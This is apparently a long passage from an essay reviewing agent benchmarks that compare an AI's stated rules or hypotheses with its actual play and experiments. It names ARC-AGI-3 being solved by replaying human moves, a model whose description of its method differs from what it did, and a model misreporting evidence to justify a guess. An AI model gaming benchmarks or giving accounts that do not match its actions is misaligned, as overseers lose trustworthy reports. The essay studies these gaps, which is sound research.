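Agent C missed the evidence against its theory by chance, but the agent in GemForge avoids the evidence that would refute its false rule because it follows that rule. This agent would score well on a test of consistency. During exploration, however, following the rule keeps it from discovering that the rule is false, as happened with many of Wason's students.

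It is less clear how much the rule lowered the agent's scores. They were 46, 81, 83, 83 and 83 over the five episodes, out of a possible 791, so the agent had stopped improving before the fifth episode. Written rules also don't always hurt in this game. With Kimi K3, EvoTest averaged 81.8% of the maximum in its best episodes, compared with 28.6% for complete histories, although both figures varied widely between trials. The paper says the example doesn't establish why the methods differ overall.

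In another GemForge run, the same model in OpenCode wrote "never combine tier-3 gems" after a failed fusion, decided that its list of recipes was complete, and repeated a plan worth 426 points. The designers' list has no recipes that start from tier-3 gems, so the rule was true if the agent numbered the tiers as they do. In that case, a judge who checked only the rule would miss the agent's mistake, which was to conclude that there was nothing left to discover.

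### Knowing the rules and still losing

In Haunted Inn, the player assigns guests to rooms without breaking hidden taboos. For example, putting an actor next to a scholar causes a haunting in both rooms, and a guest with a lantern must not sleep in the room with the mirror. In one run, Claude Opus 5 recorded both taboos. It then gave each guest a room that seemed suitable at the time, until no safe room was left for the last actor. Its next note was "I need to reserve buffer positions proactively", and it planned ahead in the next episode.

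Agent B acted against its own report, but the inn agent may have obeyed its stated taboos with every guest it placed. It lacked foresight, so its low score is little evidence of whether its report guided its choices. To test that, a tester would need to give it a revealing choice, such as a guest whose most convenient room is one the agent's own notes forbid.

The agent's score rose from 100 to 115 out of 200 after it changed its plan, but the guests had changed too, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Some guest lists are much easier than others. With the method that keeps nothing between episodes, Kimi K3's best episode scored 200 in each of the three trials, but its average was only about 71. One excellent episode is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned rules it can reuse.

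### Why the rule labels have no total

*Learn2Play Bench* does include some evidence about what agents discovered. For each game, it lists several targets and labels the evidence for each as complete, partial or insufficient. The evidence comes from recorded actions, visible comments and saved notes. The paper deliberately doesn't add up the labels to report the percentage of rules each model found.

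The main reason is that the targets measure different things. In the first five games, they require complete rules, such as all five recipes for making first-tier gems. In the others, some targets describe successful play. One target in Haunted Inn is a seating policy worth 200 points, and one in a desert-island game is a sequence of steps worth 241. A percentage based on both kinds of target would partly measure the score again, so using it to test whether high-scoring agents know the rules would be circular.

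The labels are also generous in some ways and strict in others. One trial with complete evidence is enough for the top label, even if the other trials have none, and the evidence can come from episodes that don't count towards the score. This probably explains why GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenCode has top labels for every target in a game about spreading rumours, including the best possible choices, even though its best scored episodes reached only 11 of a possible 16 people. But that model's logs are often terse, so a target can lack evidence even if the agent's successful moves depend on it. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which have the two highest peak scores among the OpenCode models, have no labels.

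Within a single game, the labels can still show that knowledge and success differ. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code got the maximum score at least once in every trial of a dungeon game, but neither it nor any other agent recorded the full map of 20 rooms. Opus 5 knew a good route to the treasure and the exit, and didn't need to know the rest.

### From winning to understanding

An agent can win a game without any theory of how it works. To show this, the ARC Prize Foundation released a program that scores 100% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by replaying human moves. The foundation therefore treats only results on its private games as evidence of progress. The designers also aim to exclude luck by making levels that random play should win less than once in 10,000 attempts, except for the easy opening levels. In AutumnBench, by contrast, random play often succeeded.

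If the situation never changes, an agent can also improve by repeating what worked before and adjusting a few moves. *Learn2Play Bench* tests for this by comparing repeated situations with changing ones. When the situation changed, Claude Sonnet 5's rate of improvement fell from 4.90 points per episode to 2.23, while Claude Opus 5's fell only from 4.10 to 3.51. In a game about choosing dishes for a king, GPT-5 Mini served the first dish on the menu at every banquet in three separate episodes, even though the menu changed and the king sometimes rejected the dish. Its notes described this policy accurately but contained no theory of the king's tastes.

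If a private game rules out copying and luck, a win shows that the agent picked up information about the world and used it, but not that it has a theory it can state. Such a theory is more likely if the agent is a language model, since it reasons in words and the games have short verbal rules. But the agent may know only the part of the rules that its route depended on, or it may recognise promising situations without knowing why, as agent D might. Anthropic's arithmetic example shows that a model can also get the right answer by one method and describe another.

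A loss is also unreliable evidence that an agent misunderstood the rules, as Haunted Inn shows. Battleday and colleagues even count a run as a loss if it reaches its limit on cost or time, which happened to five of Claude Fable 5's runs in Claude Code. A debrief from one of those runs could give a better account of the rules than one from an agent that won.

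## Rule reports compared with later performance

Two benchmarks from September and October 2026 score both an agent's rule report and its performance in the same run, so testers can check whether agents that state the rules can also use them. DiG-bench collects debriefs but does not grade them.

### Two worlds with misleading manuals

*ExplorationBench* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) puts agents in two artificial worlds. AlienCode is a small programming language with 31 hidden rules, and AlienLogic is a system for writing logical proofs that has 24 hidden rules. Each has a manual that describes how such a system normally behaves, so the manual is wrong wherever the researchers altered the world.

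In AlienCode, the command EMIT prints a value, but EMIT(100) prints 127 because the language applies an operation called XOR to every whole number in a program. XOR compares two numbers in binary and gives a 1 wherever their digits differ.

| | Decimal | Binary |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the program | 100 | 1100100 |
| Hidden number | 27 | 0011011 |
| Number printed | 127 | 1111111 |

This probe isn't enough to find the rule, because adding 27 to 100 also gives 127. EMIT(1) would distinguish the two possibilities, since XOR gives 26 and addition gives 28. XOR also undoes itself, so a program has to contain 127 to print 100. Inside a function, the language uses 53 instead of 27. PLUCK, which picks an item out of a list, counts from one, not from zero as described in the manual.

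The agent starts with the manual and a few worked examples. It then has four rounds, with up to 12 tool calls in each, to submit programs or proofs and read the results. Before the first round and after every round, the researchers test it in copies of the conversation where it can't run anything. In one copy, it states the rules it believes. In others, it attempts 70 held-out tasks, answering each three times, and an interpreter or proof checker marks the answers. The researchers discard the copies afterward, so the agent learns nothing from being tested.

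The agent never sees its own report while it solves the tasks. It sees the manual, the examples and the full record of its probes, so it can solve a task without relying on anything in the report.

The table gives the AlienCode results for all ten models. The number of rules comes from the final report in each model's best run.

| Model | Rules stated (of 31) | Accuracy, best run | Accuracy, average of three runs | Accuracy when told the rules, without exploring |
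|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27 | 89.0% | 73.5% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28 | 88.1% | 79.5% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28 | 79.0% | 39.7% | 79.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 28 | 79.0% | 38.7% | 53.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | 27 | 69.0% | 53.2% | 52.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 23 | 65.7% | 64.0% | 42.4% |
| Hy4 preview | 26 | 63.3% | 30.2% | 28.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 25 | 59.5% | 46.3% | 40.5% |
| Seed2.1 Pro | 26 | 40.0% | 24.8% | 62.9% |
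| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22 | 12.9% | 7.3% | 39.0% |

No run scored above 15.7% before exploring. Models given the same number of turns to think, but no results from the environment, had final scores between 0.5% and 11.0%. The agents therefore learned most of what they needed from their probes, but they didn't learn it reliably. Kimi K3's final scores ranged from 5.7% to 79.0% across three runs.

### How the reports are graded

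The score for an AlienCode report is the number of rules that it states correctly. The paper's appendix writes this as

rule report score = sum of J(rule, report) over the 31 rules

where J records whether the report states that rule correctly. The appendix doesn't explain who or what decides. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues do say that their benchmark needs no LLM judge, but they say it about the tasks, which a program can mark by running the answers. A person or a model may well have had to interpret the reports.

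The comparison depends on how strictly the grader judged the stated rules. If it accepted half-right rules, agents would seem to know rules but be unable to use them, when they had never fully understood them. Rejecting loosely worded rules would make agents seem to use rules they couldn't state.

The reports also vary widely for the same evidence. Before the first round, when every run had seen the same manual and examples, Kimi K3 correctly stated three rules in one run, seven in another and 16 in a third, while its accuracy was always between 1.4% and 2.4%. Some of this variation may be in what the model worked out, not only in what it wrote down. The paper measures how much task scores vary when the agent answers again from the same history, but it gives no such figure for the reports.

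AlienLogic counts how often a model correctly declines to prove a theorem that can't be proved, rather than scoring the model's report of the rules.

### Stated rules and solved tasks

The researchers knew which rules each AlienCode task required, so they could compare each final report with the tasks from the same run. In 647 cases, the report correctly stated every rule a task needed, and the agent solved the task in 73.4% of them. When the report got a required rule wrong, the agent still solved the task 34.6% of the time.

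Agents were about twice as likely to solve a task if they had stated its rules, so the reports are informative. But the reports had all the required rules right in only 647 of the 2,100 combinations of run and task. The average scores imply that agents also solved about a third of the other 1,453, which would mean that about half of all successes came on tasks for which the report omitted a required rule or got it wrong.

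Two runs by Kimi K3 show that the failures in the first group may not all be cases like agent B, which states a rule and doesn't act on it, and that the successes in the second may not all be cases like agent D, which acts on a rule it doesn't state.

| Test | Run 2: rules stated | Run 2: accuracy | Run 3: rules stated | Run 3: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before exploring | 7 | 1.4% | 3 | 2.4% |
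| After round 1 | 10 | 12.9% | 12 | 12.4% |
| After round 2 | 14 | 15.2% | 27 | 81.0% |
| After round 3 | 19 | 7.6% | 28 | 82.9% |
| After round 4 | 22 | 5.7% | 28 | 79.0% |

In run 2, the model reported more true rules after every round, but its accuracy never rose above 15.2% and fell to 5.7% by the end. One of the final tasks was to write a function that returns the last item in a list. The model correctly explained that PLUCK returns the last item when given the number 0. It then wrote 0 as 27, which is right in the main program, but inside a function 0 has to be written as 53. The language turned the 27 into 46, and the program crashed on every test because the list had no such item.

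In this run, the model applied the rule for PLUCK but failed because it lacked the rule for numbers inside functions, which 69 of the 70 tasks require. Because the model's report included the PLUCK rule, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues use the run as an example of an agent that knows important rules but fails to use them. The run is more like that of agent C, whose failure is what one would expect from its incomplete theory.

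In run 3, by contrast, the model solved 81.0% of the tasks after round 2, but its reports didn't correctly state the rule for numbers inside functions until after round 3. Nearly every task depends on this rule, so when a report omits it, almost all of the run's successes fall in the group with a missing rule. This rule may account for many of the apparent cases of agent D.

The researchers also looked at rules that disappeared from the reports. In 26 of the 30 runs, the agent correctly stated a rule at one test but not at a later one. Accuracy on the tasks that needed those rules nevertheless rose from 11.4% to 16.9%. This could mean that agents kept using rules they had stopped reporting. But each task needs several rules, so an agent that had forgotten one could still improve by discovering others. The agents also still failed most of these tasks.

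### Why a correlation of 0.85 doesn't rule this out

Across the 30 AlienCode runs, the number of rules in the final report had a correlation of 0.85 with final accuracy, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. That seems hard to reconcile with agents failing more than a quarter of the tasks whose rules they had stated.

The two figures measure different things, however. Suppose three runs state 10, 20 and 30 true rules and reach accuracies of 20%, 40% and 60%. The correlation is exactly 1, but even the best run fails 40% of its tasks, and it could have stated the rules for all of those tasks. A positive correlation shows that runs that state more true rules tend to score higher, but it can't show that the agent used a particular rule in a particular answer.

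A good round of exploration can also improve both the report and the accuracy. In its first round, GPT-5.6 Sol made one probe that revealed how both PLUCK and CARVE, a command for cutting out part of a list, count positions. By the end of the round, its report contained 28 true rules, and its accuracy had risen from 11.0% to 81.9%. Runs gained at least 30 points in one round 13 times, and 12 of those gains came in the round when the agent first correctly reported the rule for CARVE. This timing is better evidence of a link than the correlation, but agents usually found other rules in the same rounds. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues accept that their evidence here is correlational.

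The best runs in the first table show that an agent can state more rules and still score lower. Seed2.1 Pro stated 26 rules and scored 40.0%, while Qwen3.8-Max stated 23 and scored 65.7%.

### Replaying an agent's own probes

In another condition, the researchers gave each model the probes from its own best run, in the same order. The model read every result and wrote its hypotheses but didn't choose what to test. This is a stricter version of the experiment by Geng, Chen and colleagues, who gave one model the inputs that another had chosen.

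In AlienCode, the median accuracy was 67.4% when models chose their own probes and 41.2% when they received a replay of probes instead. Nine of the ten models did worse with the replay. When every model received the same fixed sequence of probes, the median was 5.7%. The researchers conclude that exploration works best when the agent designs its own experiments.

The comparison probably exaggerates that advantage, because it compares the best of three runs with a single replay. A run can be the best because its probes were good or because the model happened to interpret them well, and only the probes carry over to the replay. The median of the models' three-run averages is about 43%, close to the 41.2% for replays, but that comparison isn't fair either, because a replay uses better probes than an average run. Replays can also differ greatly from one another. Hy4 preview's three replays of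 the same probes ended at 47.1%, 10.0% and 46.7%. In AlienLogic, choosing the probes made almost no difference.

The benchmark stores every probe and collects a report before and after each round, but none of these conditions compares the two. The scores relate the report only to the tasks, so an agent that deliberately tested a rule it was unsure of gets the same score as one that found the rule by accident.

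### Supplying the rules

The researchers also gave the models the complete set of true rules. In AlienLogic, the models then scored between 95.7% and 100% without any exploration, and no model did as well by exploring. In DiG-bench, Gemini won nearly every game once it had the rules.

In AlienCode, models that received the rules without exploring scored between 28.6% and 85.2%. Seven of the ten models scored higher in the best of their runs where they had to find the rules themselves. In 26 of 30 runs, models scored higher when they received the rules after exploring than when they received them before, and the median gain across all 30 was 14.5 points. Exploring apparently gave the models practice in writing programs under strange rules as well as information about the rules.

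This makes it hard to test whether agents act on what they report. AlienCode has scores for the reports, but a model that knows every rule can still fail because the programs are hard to write. AlienLogic would suit this test better, because models there rarely fail once they have the rules, but nobody graded its reports. If an agent stated all 24 rules correctly and still failed many proofs, its report would be a poor guide to what it was doing.

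One example from AlienLogic suggests what such grading might find. The agent had to prove "not r" from the premise "p and not p". In ordinary logic, this is possible because anything follows from a contradiction. But in AlienLogic, a proof may cite each premise only once, and this proof would need to cite its premise twice, so the theorem can't be proved. After the first round, Gemini 3.8 Flash correctly declined to prove it.

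After the second round, the model tried to avoid the restriction by copying the premise to a new line, which works for simple premises but not for compound ones like this. Its report at that point still contained the restriction without the workaround. The report later included the workaround as a general rule. The model's written rule was therefore more accurate than its answers for a while, until both had the same error.

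### Rules that change without warning

*AdaExploreBench* tests whether agents notice when a rule they have learned stops being true. In each of its 256 episodes, the agent makes decisions in a setting such as a factory or a hospital. Every case has eight numbers, and the agent chooses one of four actions, from the mildest intervention to the strongest. The hidden rule uses only three of the numbers. It might add them up with different weights, for example, or depend on whichever is furthest below its threshold.

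An episode has 12 batches of eight cases. Before each batch, the agent can invent up to 16 cases and see how well every action would do on them. The rule changes after the fifth, sixth or seventh batch. A new factor replaces one of the three relevant factors, and one of the other two reverses its effect, so a high value that called for stronger action now calls for milder action, or vice versa. The instructions state that the rule may change, but not whether or when it will.

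Just before the change and again at the end, the researchers ask the agent which factors matter and the direction of each one's effect. They keep these questions and answers out of the agent's later context so that being asked can't influence its decisions.

The score for decisions gives partial credit for actions that are nearly as good as the best one:

decision score = (average credit − credit for random choices) ÷ (1 − credit for random choices)

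Random choices therefore score 0 on average and perfect ones score 100%. The factor score compares the agent's list with the true one:

factor score = 2 × correct factors ÷ (2 × correct factors + wrong factors + missing factors)

The change score applies the same formula to the differences between the agent's two reports. The researchers never ask the agent directly what changed.

| Model | Decision score | Factor score | Change score | Different probes per episode |
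|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3% | 78.3% | 63.7% | 88 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9% | 73.8% | 47.6% | 99 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.9% | 78.1% | 44.5% | 113 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7% | 65.9% | 25.9% | 42 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1% | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 20.6% | 53.2% | 10.3% | 13 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3% | 39.4% | 13.8% | 8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1% | 52.5% | 6.3% | 5 |

The lower factor scores mean less than they seem to, because an agent could score 6/11, or about 55%, by naming all eight numbers as relevant, with three correct and five wrong. Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 52.5%, did something like this. Its lists included 84.5% of the relevant factors, but only 38.2% of the factors it named were relevant.

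When the rule changed, the six models that were doing clearly better than chance lost an average of 26.9 points in the next batch, and none fully recovered. In 36.3% of episodes across all the models, the agent's final report was identical to the one it gave before the change. GPT-6 Luna gave an identical report in 65.6% of its episodes.

### What matching rankings can show

The four models with the highest decision scores rank in the same order on the change score. The researchers take this as a sign that recognising changes distinguishes good agents more clearly than the amount of exploration does.

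But that comparison uses only one average per model for each measure. Suppose a strong model reports the right change in half of its episodes and makes good decisions only in the other half, while a weak model never does either. The strong model would rank higher on both measures, even though its correct reports and good decisions never occurred in the same episode.

The correlations in the paper's Appendix I have the same limitation, because they also use just the eight model averages. They don't support the researchers' interpretation very well either, because the decision score correlates about as strongly with the number of different probes (0.92) as with the change score (0.93) and the factor score (0.92). The rank correlations for the change score and the number of probes are both about 0.91. Stronger models explore more, report better and decide better, so all of these measures rise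 together.

Some of the paper's other figures compare episodes by the same model. Episodes in which a model repeated more of its old probes after the change tended to have better change scores, with an overall correlation of 0.37. This correlation relates the agent's report to how much it re-tested, but doesn't show whether its decisions followed from what it reported.

The experiments that changed the conditions are more revealing. In one, the agent could still see past cases, the actions it took and how well those actions did. In another, the agent had to make a minimum number of probes before each batch. The table gives averages for the seven models tested in all three settings.

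| Setting | Decision score | Factor score | Change score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 32.7% | 59.9% | 22.6% |
| Past cases stay visible | 43.0% | 60.4% | 20.7% |
| Extra probes required | 31.2% | 60.0% | 26.1% |

Keeping past cases visible improved the agents' decisions by about ten points but hardly changed their reports. The agents may have copied what worked in a similar past case, without needing a better theory. They may also have learned more about the rule's weights and thresholds, which the researchers' questions didn't cover.

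For some models, by contrast, extra probing improved the reports with little or no improvement in decisions on the same episodes. Qwen3.8-27B's change score rose from 25.9% to 38.7%, but its decision score rose by only one point. GPT-6 Sol's change score rose by three points, while its decision score fell by almost eight.

The paper describes one episode in enough detail to compare a report with a decision. GPT-6 Sol was scheduling work in a factory, where falling output on a production line called for stronger action until the rule changed and rising output did instead. The model ran a good experiment, with two probes that differed only in the output trend, and the results favoured stronger action when output was rising. But in the next batch it chose the strongest action for a line whose output was falling sharply, and did badly. Its final report still linked stronger action to falling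 output.

GPT-6 Sol's report matches its decision, as agent C's does. But unlike agent C, which had no evidence against its theory, GPT-6 Sol had collected the evidence it needed. The researchers chose this episode to illustrate a mistake, so it can't show how often reports and decisions agree. They did not systematically compare the two within episodes.

### The gap between knowing and doing

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (April 2025) reports a clearer case of a model acting against its own conclusion. In the paper's button game, Gemma 2 27B usually calculated the right button and then pressed a different one. Pressing a button takes no skill, so the difficulty of the action can't explain the failure.

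In another experiment in the same paper, the researchers had the agent try every button once at the start, and Gemma 2 27B did almost as well as the standard algorithm. The model could choose well among buttons it had already tried. Its main weakness seems to have been that it tended not to try unfamiliar ones, even when by its own calculation it should have.

The researchers also trained smaller versions of the model by rewarding reasoning that led to good results. After training, the smallest version tried more of the buttons, and the trained models lost fewer points through poor choices. The paper describes this as narrowing the gap between knowing and doing, but its main results don't compare the calculated button with the pressed one again after training.

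Gemma 2 is an old model, and the researchers who studied it called for tests of larger ones. The three cases that Okcu and colleagues found in gpt-oss-20b show that such mismatches still occur, but not how common they are. The ten models in *ExplorationBench* are much stronger and used the highest reasoning settings available. They still failed 26.6% of the tasks whose rules they had stated, but those tasks required writing a correct program, which is much harder than pressing a button.

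### Why reports and performance diverge

Difficulty in carrying out the task probably explains most of those failures. When models received the complete rules after exploring AlienCode, they still failed about a quarter of the tasks on average, close to the 26.6% they failed when their own reports covered the rules. Rules they discovered and stated therefore seem to have been about as useful to them as rules they were given. The comparison is rough because the 647 cases come disproportionately from better runs and perhaps from easier tasks.

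When a model succeeds without a correct report, the simplest explanation is that the report is incomplete. Listing 31 rules at once is demanding, and a model may omit a rule that it would recall when a problem required it. Models may also become more cautious in their reports. In the condition with no results from the environment, Kimi K3 marked nine rules as unknown at the start and 27 at the end. The 27 included patterns it had correctly explained earlier, although the examples were still in its context.

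A model might also be able to use a rule that it can't put into words, as some of Wason's students may have done. The results are compatible with this but give little reason to prefer it. Language models often write out their reasoning when solving these tasks. Kimi K3's answer to the list problem, for instance, included an explanation of how PLUCK counts and how to write the number 0. Testers could search such explanations for rules that are missing from the report. If a missing rule appears there, the model can state it and the report was just incomplete.

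Researchers could also ask narrower questions, such as what happens to a number inside a function. If a model consistently wrote the right numbers in its programs but couldn't answer that question, that would be much stronger evidence that it has knowledge it can't express. Even then, it might be copying numbers from earlier programs that worked.

A further test would make the agent depend on its report. *Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a procedure of this kind, in which an agent explores for a fixed number of steps without a goal and writes a summary of what it has learned. The summary goes into the prompt of an agent that has to complete a task. The researchers compare explorers by having the same model, Qwen3-4B, do all the tasks and measuring how much its success rate improves. They measure exploration by how many items it covers on a list of places, objects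 and other facts about the environment.

Their measures show whether a summary helps another model, but not whether the explorer acts on it. AlienCode could use the same idea to study one agent. After each round, the agent could solve the tasks once with its full history and once with only the manual and its own report. If it did equally well both times, the report would contain most of what it needed. If it did much worse without the history, its success would have depended on something there that it hadn't written down.

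## Stated hypotheses compared with the experiments agents choose

The researchers behind *ExplorationBench* and *AdaExploreBench* recorded what agents believed and what they tested, but compared the beliefs only with later answers and decisions. Several other studies come closer to comparing beliefs with the experiments themselves. Suppose an agent in the room with the door says that only the lever matters. A tester could ask three things:

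- **Could the agent's probe have refuted its hypothesis?** Trying the door from a grey tile with the lever up could do so. Trying it from a blue tile could not.
- **Does the hypothesis change after a refutation?** If the door stays shut and the agent still says that only the lever matters, it hasn't learned from its own test.
- **Do the agent's actions imply the beliefs it states?** If it walks to a blue tile before every try, it is acting as if colour matters.

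An agent can be good at choosing experiments and bad at stating hypotheses, or the reverse. For example, it can design a good test and then ignore the result when it states the rule.

### Could the probe have refuted the hypothesis?

He, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked agents for explicit hypotheses in *IDEA*, which introduced RULEARN, a set of 300 text puzzles with hidden rules. In one type, the agent feeds two strings of letters into a reactor and has to work out how the reactor combines them. Feeding in A and B produces AB whether the reactor joins strings end to end or inserts one into the middle of the other. Feeding in AB and C produces ABC if the reactor joins them and ACB if it inserts one into the other, so this experiment would refute one of the two hypotheses.

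He and colleagues built an agent that writes down a hypothesis, plans a test and decides when to revise the hypothesis. It improved success rates by roughly 10% over a ReAct agent and repeated 30.2% fewer actions. After comparing the models with 50 people, the researchers concluded that models struggle to plan valid tests and are reluctant to correct their first hypothesis when evidence contradicts it. But the success rate counts only solved puzzles, so an agent gets no credit for a good test.

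WILT, a benchmark published by Banatt and colleagues in the same year, is based on Wason's number task. Its hidden rules are true-or-false functions of three variables. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) points out that neither WILT nor *Failing to Falsify* tracks how a model's hypothesis at each turn relates to the true rule. That relation determines which tests can refute the hypothesis. The table, which follows an analysis by Klayman and Ha (1987), shows this for a game whose true rule is "animal".

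| Hypothesis | Relation to the rule | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Mammal | Too narrow | Testing a non-mammal that the rule accepts, such as a trout |
| Living thing | Too broad | Testing a living thing that the rule rejects, such as an oak |
| Carnivore | Partly overlaps | Either kind of test |
| Mineral | Nothing in common | Either kind of test |
| Animal | Identical | Nothing |

A positive test uses only items that fit the hypothesis, and a negative test includes at least one that doesn't. Positive tests cannot refute a hypothesis that is too narrow, but they are the only way to refute one that is too broad.

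FalsifyBench has 100 games designed to make players start with a hypothesis that is too narrow. The player sees three items from a small category, such as vertebrates, but the true rule is a larger category, such as "animal". On each of up to 20 turns, the player can test three new items or guess the rule. With each test, it must write down its current hypothesis and its reason for choosing those items. An oracle then tells it whether all three items fit the rule. After a wrong guess, the player can continue.

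The main score is the share of games won. GPT-5.2-Chat won 75%, gpt-oss-120b won 68%, and GPT-5-Nano came last of the 12 models with 12%. Bertolazzi and colleagues also report the share of each player's tests that were positive, which they call confirmation bias. This share was 27.3% for GPT-5.2-Chat and 81.8% for Llama 4 Maverick, which often guessed instead of testing. Models with a higher share of positive tests tended to win fewer games, with a rank correlation of −0.78.

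The same pattern appears within individual models. GPT-5.2-Chat's tests were 20% positive in the games it won and 50% positive in those it lost. Bertolazzi and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all 1,200 games. Its coefficients imply that a typical player has about an 88% chance of winning if it makes only negative tests and about a 10% chance if it makes only positive ones.

The paper describes negative testing as the main driver of success, but some games may be harder in ways that affect both how often models win and how often they run negative tests. When the rule was "artifact" (a man-made object), most models won between 0% and 30% of games and also made the most positive tests. The statistical model doesn't account for the category. A player that can't think of a broader hypothesis may also have trouble thinking of a good negative test. An experiment that changed only how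 a model tests would give better evidence of whether negative testing causes success.

The labels for positive and negative tests may also be unreliable. Each model played both player and oracle, so another copy of the same model labelled the player's tests, inferring the player's intention from its written hypothesis and reason. A person checked a sample of the oracle's answers about items and guesses, but the reported check doesn't cover the intention labels.

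A second measure, which relies less on intention, is the share of tests that refuted the player's hypothesis. The researchers calculated it by having GPT-5-Mini compare the hypothesis at every test with the true rule. The share was 59.2% for gpt-oss-20b, 49.5% for GPT-5.2-Chat and 18.0% for Llama 4 Maverick. This is the most direct comparison between tests and hypotheses in any of these studies, but it was made afterwards and doesn't affect who wins.

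### One game, move by move

In one game that GPT-5.2-Chat won, the rule was "body part". The initial items were a thermoreceptor (which senses heat), a fish's lateral line (which senses movement in the water) and a third eye, all of them sense organs.

| Move | Hypothesis, shortened | Items tested | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Organs or receptors that sense the environment | Electroreceptor, Jacobson's organ, ampullae of Lorenzini | Fits |
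| 2 | Structures for detecting particular stimuli | Retina, cochlea, neuron | Doesn't fit |
| 3 | Organs for senses beyond the usual five | Magnetoreceptor, infrared pit organ, taste bud | Fits |
| 4 | Guess: sensory organs or receptors | None | Wrong |
| 5 | Sensory structures other than the main human ones | Retina, cochlea, olfactory epithelium | Fits |
| 6 | Structures involved in perception | Heart, kidney, lung | Fits |
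| 7 | Guess: anatomical body parts | None | Right |

Move 1 could not have refuted the hypothesis, because every sense organ is a body part. Move 2 was a negative test, because the model regarded a neuron as a general nerve cell and not a sense organ. The answer matched the hypothesis's prediction, so the model learned little about whether the rule was broader. A negative test refutes an overly narrow hypothesis only if the rule accepts items that the hypothesis excludes.

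That happened in move 3. Taste is one of the usual five senses, so the items should not have fit under the hypothesis, but they did. The model then guessed a broader rule, which was wrong. In move 5, it returned to the idea that the rule excludes the familiar senses and refuted it again, although the taste bud had already counted against it.

Move 6, which tested a heart, a kidney and a lung, won the game. All three fit the rule, so it could not be limited to perception, and "body part" was an obvious broader category.

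But the hypothesis in move 6 is almost the same as the guess that the oracle had rejected in move 4, and the model probably no longer believed it. The model wrote that it wanted to find out whether the rule was broader than sensory function, so it seems to have entered the idea it was testing in the space for its current hypothesis. The test was reasonable, but a tester who treated every entry as a belief would conclude that the model had ignored the oracle's answer. Asking separately for the rule the player thinks most likely and the rule it is testing would avoid this confusion.

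The paper also includes a game that GPT-5.2-Chat lost, in which the rule was "artifact". In move 12, the model used "chair", "car" and "computer" to test the hypothesis that every word that fits contains the letter "o". Two of those words have no "o", so the hypothesis predicted that they would not fit, but both did. The model still guessed the letter rule in its next move and justified the guess by claiming that all three words contained an "o".

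Later the model guessed "countable nouns", although the oracle had rejected "rock, tree, river" and "cat, dog, bird". Every accepted set so far had consisted of man-made objects, and every rejected set had included something that wasn't man-made. The model had even proposed "man-made components or parts of engineered systems" in move 10. It had enough evidence to find the rule but still lost, so a score based only on its probes would not reflect what went wrong.

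### Does the hypothesis change after a refutation?

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) looked for revisions in the transcripts of agents doing scientific tasks. They ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b more than 25,000 times in total, on tasks from eight areas. Some tasks mainly require the agent to carry out a known procedure, such as a molecular simulation, while others require it to discover something hidden, such as which metal ions a solution contains.

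To study the reasoning, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 annotate a sample of transcripts in two passes. In the first, it labelled steps as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements, updates or commitments. In the second, it drew links between them, for example from a piece of evidence to the hypothesis it contradicted. It had to support each label and link with a quotation, and software checked that the quotation appeared in the transcript. The researchers then searched the resulting diagrams for patterns.

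An agent might propose that a solution contains silver, add chloride and see no white precipitate. It has ignored evidence if it carries on without using that result, whereas dropping the hypothesis because of the result counts as a revision driven by refutation.

| Pattern | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|
| Agent never updates a belief | 71% |
| Agent ignores evidence | 68% |
| Agent leaves a hypothesis untested | 53% |
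| Agent revises a belief after a refutation | 26% |
| Agent brings several independent tests to bear on one hypothesis | 7% |

The 68% is the share of transcripts in which the pattern occurs, not the share of results that agents ignored. The rate was highest (82%) in tasks that follow a known procedure and lowest (60%) in tasks that involve testing hypotheses. Many results in a routine procedure may only confirm that a step worked, so an agent can reasonably move on without comment.

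The 26% is the share of all transcripts in which agents revised their beliefs after a refutation, not the share of refutations that led to a revision. The total includes any transcripts in which no result contradicted the agent's hypothesis. To measure how agents respond to refutation, a tester would have to count only the transcripts that contain one. If every revision after a refutation also counts as an update, most of the 29% of transcripts with any update included one driven by a refutation.

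The coding seems fairly reliable. On 25 transcripts, human coders agreed with each other 92.6% of the time and with the model 95.7% of the time. Ríos-García and colleagues also report a chance-adjusted agreement of 0.853 between the human coders, but their statistic assumes that guessing would produce agreement half the time, and the rate would be higher if one label were much more common than the others. The coding can capture only what an agent writes, so an agent that used a result without mentioning it could appear to have ignored it.

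None of this affects the agents' scores, which depend on the tasks. Unlike in FalsifyBench, the software doesn't collect a hypothesis with each experiment, so the coders have to find the hypotheses in the agents' running commentary.

The models may recognise a refutation when someone points it out. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), researchers gave models a hypothesis, such as that a drug increases the activity of a gene, then showed them individual findings. On average across many findings, every model became more confident after supporting findings and less confident after refuting ones, while inconclusive findings had little effect. The models didn't have to design an experiment or notice that a finding was relevant in the middle of a long task. But the results suggest that failures to revise a hypothesis may have more to do with using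 evidence at the right moment than with understanding it.

### Solutions that agents see and don't use

Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, tested how agents react to useful information they didn't expect. They put complete solutions inside three existing benchmarks for computer tasks and measured how often agents came across these solutions and how often they interacted with them, for example by opening the file.

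On Terminal-Bench, which consists of tasks at a computer's command line, agents came across the solution in 79–81% of runs and interacted with it in 37–50%. The difference was largest on AppWorld, where agents manage emails, calendars and the like. There, gpt-oss-120b saw a help page stating that a command would return the complete solution in 97.54% of runs, but used the command in only 0.53% of runs.

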